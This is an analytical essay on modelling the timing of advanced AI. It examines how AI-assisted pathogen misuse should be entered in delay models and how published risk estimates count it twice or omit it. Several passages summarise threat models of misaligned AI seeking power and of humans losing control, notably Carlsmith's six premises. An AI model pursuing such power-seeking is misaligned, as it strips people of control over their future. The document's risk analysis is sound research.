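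### The trade-off with takeover risk

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that AI increases biological risk until some system becomes powerful enough to eliminate it. The paper concedes that biological risk is therefore lowest when AI moves quickly from speeding up biological research to controlling everything, which complicates the case for slowing down. But takeover risk is highest in these same scenarios, because a quick transition leaves little time to solve alignment or to influence the outcome while people are still in control.

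People who think an AI takeover is unlikely tend to expect gradual progress, which means a longer period in which AI can help attackers without providing full protection. Slowing AI to prevent a takeover may lengthen that period too. An analyst whose low estimate of takeover risk assumes gradual progress therefore shouldn't combine it with a low estimate of misuse risk that assumes the period is short.

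The trade-off depends partly on the claim that only an AI with complete control could end the danger. The essay supports this claim with a dilemma. If people remain in control, some of them can use advanced biology to make weapons. If an AI controls science tightly enough to prevent this, people have lost control of their future. A government could instead direct an AI that controls everyone else, but according to the essay, this would be close to totalitarianism.

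Commenters replied that armed force already stops attackers fairly well, and that AI could speed up the oversight of biology as well as biology itself. The essay also says governments should try to stop attackers, but it predicts that AI will make this harder. Its dilemma is persuasive if the aim is to eliminate the risk. Greatly reducing the risk would be much easier, and good policing, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and better vaccines might do it while people remained in charge. In a delay model, that reduction would count as protective capability, and the exposure window could then close well before anyone built superintelligence.

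The trade-off is worst when all the additional time for alignment research falls inside the exposure window. An early pause avoids this, but researchers would then be studying weaker systems, and in Bostrom's model they learn more slowly from those. The pause would therefore have to last longer to reduce takeover risk by the same amount, although each year of it would carry less danger from misuse.

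## Counting by what a delay changes, and the errors of counting twice or not at all

An analyst can judge a delay without first classifying the pathogen attack as AI risk or background risk. The analyst only needs to compare the chance of catastrophe from any cause if governments delay advanced AI with the same chance if they don't, and the classification changes neither figure. The attack counts against the delay if the delay makes it more likely, and in favour of the delay if the delay makes it less likely.

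Bostrom comes close to this view at the start of his 2026 paper. He says the choice is "between different risky trajectories" whose whole risk profiles people have to compare, not between a safe baseline and a risky venture. But his trajectories are developing superintelligence and forgoing it, and when he says existential risk looks set to increase without superintelligence, he has technologies other than AI in mind. To account for misuse, the comparison also has to separate the uplift a delay leaves in place from the uplift it could change.

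Binder's condition for the best launch date weighs the progress of safety research against the background hazard d. Its derivation doesn't depend on what causes the catastrophe, so a pathogen made with a model already in circulation adds to d just as an asteroid does. Existing uplift therefore counts against waiting. Further uplift may or may not, because the delay can affect whether and when it occurs.

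Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment*, part of the Global Burden of Disease study for 2015, defines the attributable burden of a risk as the present disease that people would have avoided if past exposure had been different, and the avoidable burden as the future disease that people can still prevent by changing exposure now. If everyone stopped smoking today, past smoking would still cause some cancers, which would be attributable to smoking but no longer avoidable by stopping. Likewise, deaths from an open-weight model that is already public are attributable to AI, but a delay that starts now can't prevent them by withholding the model.

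The comparison also has to be causal. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* defines the effect of a risk factor as the probability of disease minus the probability of disease if someone set the factor to a baseline value. For a delay, the corresponding quantity is:

Effect of delay = P(catastrophe | do(delay)) − P(catastrophe | do(no delay))

The "do" means that somebody imposes the delay while everything else starts out the same. This differs from comparing worlds where delays happen with worlds where they don't. For example, governments may be more likely to delay AI after a near miss, so the worlds with delays could be more dangerous for reasons other than the delay.

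### One danger entered in five ways

This example uses Binder's model with illustrative inputs. The background hazard from everything except AI-enabled misuse is 0.1% a year. The transition risk starts at 10%, and safety research reduces it at a rate of 10% a year. AI-enabled misuse adds 0.2% a year. Someone who regards misuse as AI risk might instead add two percentage points to the initial transition risk, since 0.2% a year comes to about two points over ten years.

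If the analyst enters misuse as background hazard, d rises to 0.3% a year. The acceptable transition risk is then 0.003/0.103, or 2.9%, and the wait is 10·ln(0.10/0.0291), or 12.3 years. If the analyst enters misuse as AI risk, d stays at 0.1%, so the acceptable transition risk is 0.001/0.101, or 0.99%. The starting risk is 12% instead of 10%, and the wait is 10·ln(0.12/0.0099), or 24.9 years.

| Where the analyst enters misuse | Background hazard, per year | Initial transition risk | Risk worth accepting | Optimal wait |
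|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 23.1 years |
| Background hazard | 0.3% | 10% | 2.9% | 12.3 years |
| AI risk | 0.1% | 12% | 1.0% | 24.9 years |
| Both | 0.3% | 12% | 2.9% | 14.2 years |
| Background hazard, existing uplift only | 0.15% | 10% | 1.5% | 19.1 years |

The last row assumes that existing models supply only 0.05 of the 0.2 percentage points. The other 0.15 would require new models, which nobody has during the pause. Comparing the world with and without the pause then gives a wait of 19.1 years. If existing models already supplied all 0.2 points, the same comparison would give 12.3 years, and the people who count misuse as background would have been right. To choose the entry, an analyst therefore needs to know what the models already in circulation can do.

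Counting misuse twice gives a wait of 14.2 years. This isn't a compromise between the two columns, because adding misuse to d shortens the wait by about 11 years, while adding it to the transition risk lengthens the wait by only about two. Finding the double count also doesn't show which way to correct the answer. The 14.2 years is about two years too long if all the uplift already exists, and about five years too short if only a quarter of it does.

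The waits vary much more than the outcomes do. If a quarter of the uplift exists, all five waits give a 95.3% to 95.7% chance of a good outcome. If all of it exists, waiting 24.9 years instead of 12.3 lowers the chance from 93.6% to 92.0%. That is still a large loss, since a 1.5-point rise in the risk of extinction means about 120 million expected deaths. But a 12-year gap between two recommendations may make the choice between them seem more important than it is.

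### Why the AI-risk entry fails

The model applies the progress of safety research to the whole transition risk, so by the end of the 24.9-year wait it has cut the two points of misuse risk to less than 0.2. Alignment research would do as little about these attacks as about the misuse after deployment that worries Nielsen. If the two points stay fixed while the takeover risk falls, the wait is 23.3 years, so nearly all the extra time in the AI-risk row comes from assuming that alignment research also stops attackers.

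The entry also puts the danger at the wrong time, because transition risk takes effect only at launch. That hides the main reason misuse of existing models would make a long wait worse.

Converting a yearly hazard into a single figure also requires the analyst to assume how long the wait will last, which is what the model is supposed to find. Two percentage points represent 0.2% a year only if the wait lasts about ten years. Over 24.9 years, 0.2% a year adds up to almost five points.

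Misuse belongs with the transition risk if only the launch makes it possible, as when somebody turns the deployed system into a weapon. This misuse should still have its own rate of decline, which would depend more on defences and access controls than on alignment.

### When the delay changes further uplift

The 19.1-year result assumes that developers can go straight from the pause to advanced AI. They would more likely spend some years releasing stronger systems that help attackers before any system protects people. Suppose this period lasts four years and the new systems add 0.15% a year to the hazard throughout. Their further uplift to attackers then adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk in total.

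A pause before the development years may only postpone this danger. People face the same 0.6 points of danger later, so it appears in both totals and cancels out. The best launch date is still 19.1 years away, after about 15 years of pause and four of development. That date would be the same if the new systems were twice as dangerous. The years people gain before the attacks would count in Bostrom's model but not in Binder's.

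A pause may prevent some of the attacks if people use it to build defences. Suppose each year of preparation removes 5% of the danger from the new systems. The first year of the pause then lowers that danger by 0.03 percentage points, which offsets a fifth of the 0.15% hazard people face during that year.

A slowdown may instead prolong the danger. At half speed, the four years of development become eight, and further uplift adds 1.2 points of risk instead of 0.6. The extra 0.6 points count against the slowdown, even though they come from models that did not exist when it began.

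Further uplift also becomes existing uplift once developers release the systems that provide it. If a pause starts after the four development years, people face the full 0.3% a year during it, and the best launch date is 12.3 years from now instead of 19.1. So an analyst has to specify when the delay starts before sorting uplift into the two kinds.

### Why joint causes invite double counting

The attack in the pathogen case required both AI and modern biotechnology, so removing either would have prevented it. It would be reasonable for an AI specialist to include the attack in an estimate of AI risk and for a biosecurity specialist to include it in an estimate of pandemic risk, but anyone who adds the two estimates counts the attack twice.

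Epidemiologists have long had this problem with diseases that have several causes. Their usual measure is the attributable fraction, the share of cases that would disappear if people who are exposed to a risk factor had the same risk as people who aren't. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, writes it as:

AF = [P(D) − P(D | not exposed)] / P(D)

Here P(D) is the chance of disease in the whole population over some period. Levine points out that the fractions usually sum to more than 100% when researchers calculate them one factor at a time. The same heart attack can be attributable to both high blood pressure and high cholesterol if lowering either would have prevented it.

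The same thing happens with biological attacks. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack over the next decade is 2.0%. Without AI it would be 0.5%, without modern biotechnology 0.2%, and without either 0.1%. AI's attributable fraction is (2.0 − 0.5)/2.0, or 75%, and biotechnology's is (2.0 − 0.2)/2.0, or 90%. These add up to 165%, although removing both causes would prevent only 95% of the risk. The sum is too high because attacks that need both AI and biotechnology are counted in both fractions.

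| What the attack needs | Chance over the decade | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor modern biotechnology | 0.1% | 5% |
| AI only | 0.1% | 5% |
| Modern biotechnology only | 0.4% | 20% |
| Both | 1.4% | 70% |

Attacks that need both AI and biotechnology are included in AI's 75% and in biotechnology's 90%. An analyst who added 1.5 percentage points from a report on AI to 1.8 from a report on biotechnology would get 3.3 points for a danger of 2.0 points.

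One way to prevent double counting is to keep the joint share separate, as the table does. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes a similar method, which gives each class of causes its own weight so that the weights add up to 100%. This doesn't show how much a delay would prevent, because that depends on how much of the AI share comes from models that already exist.

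A cruder remedy is to give every death exactly one cause. The Global Burden of Disease study does this, as Wang (2026) explains in *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*. If a hundred people die with both HIV and tuberculosis, the study attributes all hundred deaths to HIV. The totals then add up, but Wang warns against reading the figure for each cause as the number of deaths that removing it would prevent. For instance, some of the people who no longer got malaria would fall ill with something else. She also asks whether the deaths from HIV and tuberculosis are really no reason to research better antibiotics.

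Counting AI-enabled misuse in a single column avoids counting deaths twice, but it hides the fact that different measures could prevent the same deaths. Putting every death from a pathogen made with AI's help under pandemics would make restrictions on AI appear useless against it, and putting every death under AI would make checks on DNA orders appear useless. The Global Burden of Disease study also favours causes that act directly on the body, so its rule would attribute all the deaths to the virus and none to AI. That may be sensible for a death certificate, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to delay AI.

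### Shares that use different totals

Separate estimates for two causes can sum to more than their combined effect, even when no case has two causes. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk and a different 30% have one that triples it. The attributable fractions are 16.7% and 37.5%, which sum to 54.2%, but the fraction for both exposures together is about 44%.

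In a group of 1,000 people with a baseline risk of 1%, there would be ten cases if nobody were exposed. One exposure doubles the risk of 200 people, which adds two cases, and another triples the risk of 300 others, which adds six, making 18 in all. Together the exposures are responsible for eight of the 18, or 44%. But the formula for a single exposure leaves the cases added by the other out of the total, so the fractions it gives, two out of 12 and six out of 16, are both too large.

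Risk estimates from separate sources can be incompatible in the same way. One forecaster might estimate AI's share of pandemic risk assuming biotechnology stays as it is today, while another estimates the share due to better biotechnology assuming AI stays as it is. Applying both percentages to a forecast where both technologies improve would give the wrong number of percentage points, even if nobody counted any attack twice. It is safer to use absolute probabilities for clearly described worlds, as in the example with AI and biotechnology, and calculate any shares afterwards.

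### What "without AI" means

An attributable fraction also depends on what counts as exposure. Levine notes that researchers could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over 15 without learning anything useful about its causes. "AI-enabled" can become just as broad. If almost everyone uses AI to search, translate and plan, almost every attacker will have used it, and an analyst who counts any such attack as AI-enabled could attribute nearly all terrorism to AI. Uplift avoids this problem because it includes only the difference AI makes.

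Measuring that increase usually requires statistics, because a single attack may not reveal it. *Methodological Framework for World Health Organization Estimates of the Global Burden* discusses aflatoxin, a mould toxin that raises the risk of liver cancer. Researchers can estimate how many cancers it causes in a population but can't say that it caused a particular one. Similarly, if AI raises the chance that a group makes its pathogen from 1% to 3%, as in the earlier example, it is responsible for two-thirds of the successes among such groups, but investigators may not be able to tell which ones. Finding a chatbot's instructions in the laboratory would prove that the group used AI, but not that it would have failed without it.

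Levine's main point is that we can learn little about prevention from an attributable fraction unless someone can name an intervention that would achieve the reduction. Reducing obesity through diet and exercise would affect mortality differently from reducing it through liposuction, so there is no single number of deaths that "eliminating obesity" would prevent. "Without AI" is ambiguous in the same way. Nobody can remove all AI, and the interventions people discuss, such as pausing frontier development or restricting access to the most capable models, would each remove a different part of the uplift.

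In the example with AI and biotechnology, AI accounts for 1.5 of the 2.0 percentage points. If existing models account for a third of that 1.5, a pause would leave 0.5 points in place and avoid at most 1 point. Counting all 1.5 points as a benefit of pausing would overstate the benefit by at least 50%.

### AI as a risk factor

Ord's distinction between risks and risk factors deals with the same overlap. He took the idea of a risk factor partly from research on the global burden of disease, which estimates both how many people die of each disease and how much less ill health there would be if nobody smoked. Adding the deaths from smoking to the deaths from lung cancer would count many deaths twice.

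Ord put the total existential risk this century at about one in six and linked a tenth of it to great-power war. That tenth, about 1.7 percentage points, is already part of his total. So is any contribution AI makes to the risk from engineered pandemics, which he put at 1 in 30. If AI accounted for a third of that risk, an analyst who added those 1.1 points to the AI entry would have to subtract them from the pandemic entry to keep the total unchanged.

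Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, propose that AI well short of AGI can be a risk factor for other existential catastrophes. The most direct route they describe is deliberate misuse, in which somebody uses AI to design a dangerous pathogen. They admit this is speculative, and support it mainly with AI's success in predicting how proteins fold. Other routes involve no attacker. For instance, algorithms that spread misinformation could make people less willing to accept quarantine or vaccination, which would make even a natural pandemic deadlier. Rivalry between states over AI could encourage some of them to develop biological weapons, and could also lead developers to neglect safety when they build AGI.

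A delay model can easily omit these indirect effects. A natural pandemic made worse by misinformation is neither AI-enabled misuse nor an AI takeover, and an analyst who estimates d from historical pandemics will miss any increase that AI has caused since. If the algorithms responsible are already in use, pausing frontier AI won't remove that increase, so it belongs in d.

The effects of rivalry, however, may properly appear twice. Rivalry could raise d by making biological war more likely, and raise the transition risk by making an unsafe launch more likely. Double counting means entering the same catastrophe twice, and a biological war and an AI takeover are different catastrophes. An analyst who deletes AI from a model wherever it appears a second time may remove real risk.

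The paper is better evidence that such routes are plausible than that they add a lot of risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen assign no probabilities to them and say they aren't assessing AI's net effect on existential risk. A delay model needs the net effect, since AI could also help people detect a pandemic or develop treatments. The forum entry *existential risk factor* uses the term "existential security factor" for anything that makes an existential catastrophe less likely, and an AI system could be both a risk factor and a security factor. Delaying it would postpone its help to both attackers and defenders.

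The comment *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* gives two reasons to doubt that the distinction is useful at all. The first is that if a factor makes a risk more likely, then in terms of probability the risk also makes the factor more likely, so the two seem interchangeable. This is correct about correlation, but a decision about delay depends on causes. Restricting AI might prevent some engineered pandemics, whereas preventing pandemics would do little to stop AI. The second reason is that one thing can be both, as climate change might be. This is sound, and Ord himself allowed that AI might be both. A single figure for "AI risk" therefore can't show which dangers an analyst has included.

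### A test for counting errors

An analyst can check a delay model by picking one specific attack, such as the release of an AI-assisted pathogen in the fifth year of the delay, and identifying which inputs would have to change if that attack became impossible.

1. If no input would change, the model omits the attack.
2. If more than one input would change, the model counts the attack twice.
3. If exactly one input would change, check that the model treats it as it would treat the real danger. Risk from existing models should accumulate for as long as the wait lasts, and alignment research should not make it disappear.
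4. Run the model again without the delay. The chance of the attack should differ between the two runs only if the delay would really change it.

McAleese's first comparison fails because it leaves out AI-assisted pathogens released before a superintelligent system exists. Its background risk excluded engineered pandemics, and its AI risk covered only catastrophes that such a system would cause.

Bostrom's results with doubled mortality account for misuse better. An attack during the pause raises mortality before launch, and it does not change the launch risk as long as the figure for that risk covers only what happens after launch. His results on speeding up AI are flawed from the start because they leave out the harm from AI helping attackers sooner.

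The test is harder to apply when the inputs come from other people's forecasts, because a figure called "AI risk" or "pandemic risk" may or may not include pathogens that people make with AI's help. The analyst has to find the exact question that the forecasters answered.

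## Where published risk estimates put AI-enabled misuse

Delay models take many of their inputs from forecasts made for other purposes, and those forecasts differ in how they classify AI-enabled misuse. Some estimates of AI risk cover every catastrophe that AI contributes to, while others cover only those in which an AI system escapes human control.

### Ord's separate entries for AI and pandemics

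Ord's 1 in 10 for AI in *The Precipice* is for "unaligned artificial intelligence", and his 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is a separate entry. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned" means and has no other entry for AI. It lists five dangers that the 1 in 10 might cover:

- AI that isn't trying to do what its operators want
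- AI that is trying, but makes a catastrophic mistake
- AI that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator
- AI that serves the values people think they have instead of better ones
- AI that causes harm as a by-product, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategy

Ord mostly discusses an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions "other threats", among them the "deliberate misuse of extremely powerful AI systems". According to the post, it is unclear whether his figure includes these threats, omits them because he thinks they are negligible, or omits them even though they are substantial. On the last reading, his list gives no estimate for part of the danger from AI. Even if his figure includes these threats, it might not cover the pathogen case, because the group could have used an ordinary commercial product rather than an extremely powerful system.

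In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord discusses language models that help bioterrorists as part of pandemic risk, before he turns to AI. He argues that biotechnology was already becoming available to people with less skill and simpler laboratories, and that language models speed up this trend without changing the kind of risk. This suggests that AI-assisted pathogens fit most naturally under his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics.

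But he chose that number before ChatGPT existed, and in 2024 he still called help from language models a very recent development. The 1 in 30 may therefore cover AI-assisted attacks in principle but include little of the uplift that has appeared since. Anyone using it today should consider whether to raise it, rather than assume that the AI entry already includes that uplift.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

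In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast catastrophes from several causes, including AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens. Superforecasters are people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions. In their account of the biological results, Bridget Williams and the institute define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

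These thresholds concern the number of deaths, not their cause. If people used AI to design a pathogen that killed a billion people, the death toll would meet the threshold for both an AI question and an engineered-pathogen question. Whether the event would count under both depends on the full resolution criteria for attributing deaths to AI. An analyst has to check those criteria before adding the tournament's two figures.

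The organisers asked about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens in separate surveys before and after the tournament because they feared that open discussion would spread dangerous ideas. Participants gave no written reasons in these surveys, so readers can't check whether a particular forecaster had AI in mind.

Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for deaths from pathogens overall, but the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory leaks and bioweapons. Williams and the institute suggest, as one possible explanation, that experts were also counting pathogens a rogue AI might release on purpose. The bioweapons questions covered states and "non-state actors", meaning any person, group or organisation without official ties to a state. An AI acting alone might be neither, but the pathogen group would be a non-state actor whether or not it used AI.

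A pathogen forecast can include the risk of an AI takeover as well as misuse. If an analyst uses such a forecast as the background hazard and adds a transition risk from another source, the risk of a rogue AI attacking with a virus is counted twice.

The seven specialists in biological risk who completed the final survey put the chance of extinction from pathogens by 2100 at about 1%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.012%. Williams and the institute compare these estimates with Ord's 3.3% but warn that the outcomes differ. Ord's figure covers only engineered pandemics, while the tournament's figures also include natural pathogens. Ord also counts permanent collapse short of extinction, which the tournament's figures exclude.

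### Definitions that leave misuse out

Some AI estimates clearly exclude the pathogen case. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report that long predates his essay on restraint, estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2070 from an argument with six premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
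3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over people.
5. The problem grows until humanity has lost power completely.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

He assigned a rough probability to each premise and reached an overall estimate of about 5%. The pathogen attack does not satisfy the fourth premise, because the AI did what its users asked and did not seek power for itself.

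Carlsmith's 5% can be combined fairly well with Ord's pandemic entry if that entry includes AI-assisted pathogens, though neither covers AI-enabled cyberattacks. Carlsmith's figure is hard to compare with Ord's 1 in 10. It may be lower because Carlsmith was less worried about takeover, because he stopped at 2070, or because Ord's entry includes dangers that Carlsmith excluded, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give an estimate of misuse risk.

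The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a large international group of experts, sorts AI risks into three broader categories: malicious use, which includes biological and cyber attacks; malfunctions, which include loss of control; and systemic risks. Under this scheme, the pathogen attack is an AI risk. An analyst who adopts these categories and also borrows Ord's 1 in 30 is therefore combining two schemes that classify the same attack differently.

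### An attempt to sort every AGI catastrophe

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry in an essay competition run by the funder Open Philanthropy, divides AGI catastrophes into those that involve loss of control over an AGI system and those that don't, so that the classes don't overlap and together cover everything. The second class covers "malintent or misuse of an AI system controlled by humanity", and it includes AI-assisted bioweapons and a higher risk of nuclear war.

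The essay first estimates the total risk of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 38% chance that the human population would fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100. They gave a 46% chance that an AI failure would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. Multiplying these gives about 17%. The essay divides this by 65%, its figure for the chance of AGI by 2070, and gets a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe given AGI by then.

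The essay then splits the 26% across a tree of scenarios, which branch on whether competition is intense or mild, AI progress is fast or slow, one AGI dominates or several coexist, and the AGI is aligned or not. For example, the branch with mild competition, slow progress and a single aligned AGI receives 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7% of the total. The essay assigns 99% of that branch to catastrophes without loss of control. In the most dangerous branches, which have several misaligned AGIs, loss of control accounts for up to 70%. The essay also estimates how often people could recover.

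| Outcome, given AGI by 2070 | With loss of control | Without loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity can't recover | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Humanity can recover | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

Catastrophes without loss of control make up about half of the catastrophes from which humanity can't recover and about two-thirds of all catastrophes. The first row fits a model like Binder's, which counts only permanent losses, while the last row fits one like Bostrom's, which counts the deaths of people now alive. The two models would therefore use different shares from the same source.

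Neither 6.0% nor 16.9% is an estimate of misuse. The class without loss of control also includes stable totalitarianism, competitive pressures that gradually erode human values, and a disappointing future in which people lock in mediocre choices. The essay gives no separate figure for biological attacks. It also says little about cyberattacks. When a commenter pointed this out, the reply was "I don't think we've actually thought about this."

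Some catastrophes fit both classes. For instance, a misaligned AGI might damage public debate so badly that a nuclear war follows. The essay puts such mixed cases under loss of control. That prevents double counting in the model, but the other class then leaves out some catastrophes in which human decisions played a part.

The essay's 17% total poses a harder problem because it comes from Metaculus forecasters, who were dividing global catastrophes among causes. Nuclear and biological catastrophes accounted for most of the risk not attributed to AI, and some forecasters may have counted an AI-assisted pandemic as biological. If so, the 17% excludes those attacks, and the essay's classes can't recover them because they only divide that total.

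Dividing by 65% causes a smaller problem. It is correct only if every AI catastrophe happens in a world that has AGI by 2070. But the pathogen group might succeed years before AGI arrives, or in a world where it never does.

### McAleese's borrowing from Ord

McAleese used Ord's list for both AI risk and background risk. He adjusted the AI figure because Ord's 10% assumes that humanity will make a serious effort to reduce the risk, whereas a delay model needs the risk of launching AI now. He guessed that this risk might be 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment research, and settled on 50% because researchers had done some.

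For the other side, McAleese copied Ord's entries without adjustment. When he discusses these other risks, AI appears only as an aligned superintelligence that could protect people from them. He never considers that weaker AI might speed up biotechnology or help someone misuse it because, as his introduction explains, he thought systems such as GPT-3 lacked the understanding to be a significant existential risk. He thought a system would need to carry out complex plans or invent powerful technologies to become one. This test covers only what an AI could do alone, so the pathogen group's system could fail it and still make the attack possible.

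The omission weakens one of the arguments McAleese considers for hurrying AI. The argument is that humanity would face only the risk from AI if superintelligence arrived first, but would face the risks from both technologies if synthetic biology did. He calls this a "reordering" strategy, and his main objection is that it leaves less time for alignment. If AI accelerates biology, there is another objection, because faster AI would also bring the dangerous biology forward. Superintelligence might still come first, but by a smaller margin than if the two technologies were independent.

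Leaving out AI-enabled misuse matters less for his comparison of yearly rates. On his numbers, existing AI would have to make engineered pandemics about thirty times as likely, raising the risk from about 0.03% to 1% a year, before another year of delay did as much harm as good. A smaller increase could still greatly reduce the benefit of delay.

### What Jones's single figure covers

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much existential risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. He describes the risk as coming from a superintelligence "misaligned with human values" and does not account separately for misuse or for extinction from other causes.

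In Jones's simpler model, people run an advanced AI for T years. Consumption grows at a rate g while it runs, and the chance of survival is e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk from AI. The best choice is to stop the AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, has risen to g/δ. Jones puts that value at 6 for the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them compared with staying alive.

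With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, people should stop using AI when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. If an extra dollar loses value fairly slowly as people get richer (Jones uses logarithmic utility), reaching that point takes 40 years and carries a one in three chance of extinction. At a risk of 2% a year, people should stop when a year of life is worth 5 years of consumption. It is already worth 6, so they should never start. Jones calls both risk values "completely made up".

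His answer is very sensitive to δ, so how δ is defined matters. Suppose AI-enabled misuse has a 0.2% chance each year of killing everyone. If an analyst adds this to δ, raising it from 1% to 1.2%, g/δ falls to 8.3 and the best running time falls from 40 years to about 23. If the analyst instead treats it as a background risk that applies whatever people do with AI, the best running time stays at 40 years, because in this model such a risk lowers the value of every option by the same proportion.

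Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Tom Houlden adds it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, where the yearly AI risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% or 20% for each year of a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code he used to calculate optimal pauses, so the pause lengths in his original table are unreliable. The model can include extinction risks from sources other than AI through its discount rate, because a 1% yearly chance of extinction from such a source has the same effect as discounting the future by 1% a year.

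Neither the AI risk nor the discount rate suits the pathogen case. If misuse is counted in the AI risk, the pause reduces it, and it threatens nobody until people switch the AI on. If misuse is counted in the discount rate, it applies during the pause, as the danger from existing AI systems should, but it continues at the same rate forever, even after AI can protect people. To represent an exposure window, the model would need a hazard that begins with today's systems and ends when protection arrives.

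In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) defines AI risk more broadly, to include both superintelligence itself and "bad actors" who might use AI to invent a virus far deadlier than smallpox. His baseline is a 1% chance of extinction over about a decade. Using this 1% in a model of alignment research assumes that such research also stops people from using AI to make viruses.

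To show that experts take the danger seriously, he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The median estimate was 5% when the survey asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, which includes misuse. It was 10% when the survey asked about the same outcomes from people's inability to control advanced AI, which excludes most misuse. Because the narrower question produced the higher median, subtracting it from the broader one to estimate the risk from misuse would give a negative number.

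Jones suggests including other existential risks in the discount factor, and cites Ord for the possibility that they are small. Ord's pandemic estimate may include AI-assisted viruses, so this could count them twice. Double counting would hardly matter in the discount factor, because Ord's 1 in 30 per century is about 0.3% per decade and would reduce the value of the future by only that proportion. Adding the same 0.3% to the AI risk instead would increase that risk by a third.

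### A pacing model limited to loss of control

A newer paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), studies limits on how dangerous AI development may be each month and how late it may run. It leaves out misuse because it defines catastrophe as an "irreversible loss of human control over AI" and models no other hazard. Its numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the risk at 75% if AI develops at full speed.

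His model's structure would suit misuse better than his definition does. One part of the hazard builds up for every month that an AI model of a given capability is in use, even during a pause, and existing uplift behaves the same way. But safety knowledge reduces the whole hazard in his model, which would be wrong for the hazard from attackers if that knowledge were mainly about alignment.

The AI Futures Project proposed a monthly cap on each company's existential risk, for example 1%, while Gan applies a similar cap to loss of control alone. In his scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times too dangerous without safety research, and halving the danger takes about three months of research with all of a company's computing power. Meeting the cap therefore takes at least 17 months. If misuse used up a fifth of the cap and alignment research did not reduce it, the remaining hazard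 would have to fall by a factor of about 71, which would take roughly another month.

### What each source includes

| Source | What its AI figure includes | What its non-AI figure includes | Error from mixing it with another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI takeover; misuse is unclear | Engineered pandemics, probably with AI-assisted ones | Adding a broad AI figure to his 1 in 30 counts AI-assisted pathogens twice |
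| 2022 tournament (Williams) | Catastrophes that its criteria attribute to AI | Engineered and natural pathogens, perhaps with some that an AI releases | Adding a takeover figure to the pathogen figure may count a rogue AI's virus twice |
| Carlsmith | Misaligned AI that seeks power, by 2070 | None | Pairing it with pandemic risk that assumes no AI leaves misuse out |
| AI Impacts survey | All AI advances, or only failure to control AI, depending on the question | None | Using the broad answer as takeover risk makes alignment research appear to prevent misuse |
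| *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* | Loss of control, and separately misuse with several other dangers | None | Using the second class as a misuse figure adds unrelated dangers; adding Ord's 1 in 30 may count some pathogens twice |
| McAleese | Catastrophes that a superintelligence causes | Ord's entries, with no adjustment for AI | Pairing his AI risk with his yearly state risks leaves AI-assisted pathogens out |
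| Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* | Misaligned superintelligence | None | Replacing his figure with a broad one makes misuse a reason to run AI for less time |
| Houlden | Yearly risk while people run the AI | Other extinction risks, through the discount rate | Using a broad AI figure makes a pause reduce misuse of existing models |
| Jones, *How Much Should We Spend* | Bad actors and superintelligence | Other existential risks, through the discount factor | Adding Ord's 1 in 30 to the AI risk counts AI-assisted viruses twice |
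| Gan | Loss of control only | None | Applying a cap on all existential risk to this figure leaves no room for misuse |

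## How much AI raises the chance of biological and cyber catastrophe

A delay model needs an estimate of the yearly risk that people add by misusing AI, and none of the published estimates above isolates it. The evidence on biological attacks is more direct, but the estimates it supports differ widely. Expert forecasts suggest that AI could add more than one percentage point a year to the chance of a major epidemic. The largest laboratory trial suggests that the AI systems of mid-2025 added roughly 0.04 points.

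### What forecasters expect

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The median expert put the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%.

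They then described thirteen things AI might be able to do by early 2026 and asked how each would change the forecast. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. If AI could do that, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%. Some other capabilities raised the experts' forecast by a similar amount, and the generalists gave similar answers.

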